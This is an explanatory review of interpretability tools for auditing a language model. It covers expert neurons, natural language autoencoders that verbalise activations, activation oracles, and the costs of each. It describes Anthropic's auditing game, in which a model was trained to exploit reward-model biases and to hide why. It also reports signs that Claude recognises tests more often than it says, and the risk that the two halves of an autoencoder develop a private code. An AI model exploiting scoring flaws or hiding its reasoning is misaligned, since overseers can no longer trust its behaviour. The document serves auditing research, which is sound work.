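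Expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of how the models route tokens. inneratom-ai found that these neurons look selective on the tokens routed to them, but in two models, grouping the same tokens by k-means instead made the neurons look almost as selective. This has not yet been checked on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

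The descriptions may also be less accurate in harder comparisons. Telling passages that activate a "Colorado" neuron from random text is easy, since random text rarely mentions Colorado. A fairer test would include near misses, such as passages about Utah. Tigges and colleagues also got their best predictions where neurons fire strongly. They argue that these cases affect the model most, but a rare concept could still depend on many weak activations, and this would barely show in the average loss.

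In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters objects that results like these depend on the texts that researchers use. Interpretability is meant to explain and predict problems in unfamiliar situations, so a method should also work on jailbreaks, gibberish, strange tokens and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. As a standard, testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A team looking for unknown problems has particular reason to apply this standard, since those problems are most likely to occur on unusual text.

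### Language models that describe activations

A team can have a language model describe a whole activation in words instead of breaking it into parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents models trained at Anthropic to do this. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from this description alone, so it acts like an SAE's decoder with text in place of the latents.

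The first of two training stages prepares the verbalizer, which otherwise writes nonsense because it has never seen a mid-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at a random point and summarise what a language model would need to keep track of there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the pair typically explained 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations.

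The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes several descriptions z, and each receives the reward

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Suppose four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.40, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.55. The average is 0.40, so training makes the second and third descriptions more likely and the fourth less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent to rebuild h more accurately from the same descriptions. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point, so that its text remains readable. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variation, though the researchers first scaled all activations to the same length, so this isn't directly comparable with the figures for SAEs.

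The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even to make sense, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

But the descriptions contain many false statements. For example, one NLA description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation, though it was not in the text. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers can check statements about the text against the text, but they can't check statements about the model's internal state this way.

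The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, and often before the question contained any plausible hint. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

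NLAs also suggest that Claude recognises tests more often than it says so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. As a check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic. The signs became less frequent or stayed the same in all eleven tests, although several differences were within the noise. The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, so they are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model is aware of being tested.

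### What an NLA costs a small team

Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B with reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the explained variation from 38% to 71%. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,150, excluding the first stage of training. If GPU time grows in proportion to model size, an NLA for the team's 8-billion-parameter model would take about 170 GPU-hours, or $340. That is 17 times the cost of the team's SAE with 131,072 latents, but far less than the cost of having an agent describe every neuron.

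The team may be able to use an existing natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead of training one. kitft's *NLA Models* collection includes NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20, Gemma-3-12B at layer 32, Gemma-3-27B at layer 41 and Llama-3.3-70B at layer 53. The Qwen NLA explains 75% of the variation on its own mixture of training text, according to *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. Neuronpedia (2026) offers a web interface for trying NLAs, so the team would not need its own hardware to test them. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, a smaller independent version by AlexWortega, trains small adapters instead of the whole model. The collection has no NLA for Llama-3.1 8B, so it might be simplest for the team to study its questions on Qwen2.5-7B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model, although they did not study this carefully.

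A team could also translate activations from one model to another. A linear map from Qwen2.5's activations to Gemma 3's was enough for Gemma's verbalizer to produce descriptions that reliably reflected the meaning of Qwen's SAE latents. The same method might work for Llama-3.1 8B. Fitting the map would cost a few cents, but the team would have to test the map on passages whose content they already know.

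Running an NLA takes a lot of compute because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. If the team's GPU generates 2,000 tokens per second, describing 50 tokens in each of 100 answers takes about 21 minutes. Describing all 20 million tokens in its 100,000 answers would take 58 days. The team should therefore use a method that needs less compute to find a suspicious group of answers, then run the NLA on a sample of them.

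Researchers have also built models that answer questions about activations, which Karvonen and colleagues call activation oracles. Pan and colleagues developed one way to train them. They take activations from conversations in which an instruction determines some property of the answer, such as its subject, and train the model to answer questions about that property. An oracle can answer a question like "Is the user a doctor?" without a new labelled dataset, which makes it more flexible than a probe. It is less suitable for discovering concepts, because someone still has to think of the question.

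The question can also suggest the answer, so an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes gave confident but made-up explanations. Oracles trained from an NLA were better than those trained from the plain model, but a much simpler preparation, in which the model learns to reproduce the text just before the activation, was often as good and took less compute.

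### The auditing game

Anthropic's auditing game, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares several of these methods on the same discovery problem. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 biases shared by the systems used to score AI answers. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. An auditor wins by discovering that these behaviours all come from the model exploiting what it knows about the scoring system.

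SAEs helped auditors in the early versions of the game, but so did a simple search for training documents with a related meaning. Marks later said this was one of the results that lowered his opinion of interpretability's advantage, because it showed that people can understand training data without such tools more easily than he had realised. In follow-up work, Bricken and colleagues found that AI auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for those documents.

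For the 2026 version, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an SAE and an NLA on general text only. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea connecting them. The NLA's output sometimes named that idea directly, and in some cases even the Oxford study.

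The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because both of its parts started as copies of the audited model, so they already contained what the model had learned from the invented documents. The NLA therefore didn't have to learn the concept from its own training text. This doesn't make the test unfair, since the same would be true in a real audit. The result also depended on the choice of layer, as an NLA at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not their common cause. The researchers had also changed the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

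At a success rate of 12 to 15%, most audits still fail. If runs were independent, the team would need about 14 to 18 of them for a 90% chance of at least one correct report. It would then have to check each proposed cause with new prompts to identify the correct report.

Text search did best when the auditors could search only the data from the first training stage, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model", the usual name for such a scoring system, and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA did not help in this setting. Auditors who could also search the later training data did worse because they expected the cause to be there and spent most of their time on it. The NLA did help these auditors.

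Search is also the cheapest of these methods for a small team. Indexing 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each with a 500-million-parameter embedding model takes about four minutes on the H100 and costs 14 cents. The team can confirm a result by reading the document, then test whether it matters by removing similar documents and repeating the fine-tuning. But somebody must already have a rough idea of the cause to write a query, and the team must have the data. It can search its own fine-tuning examples and its users' messages, but not the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama-3.1 8B. If the bad answers come from that training, the team has to look for the cause in the model itself.
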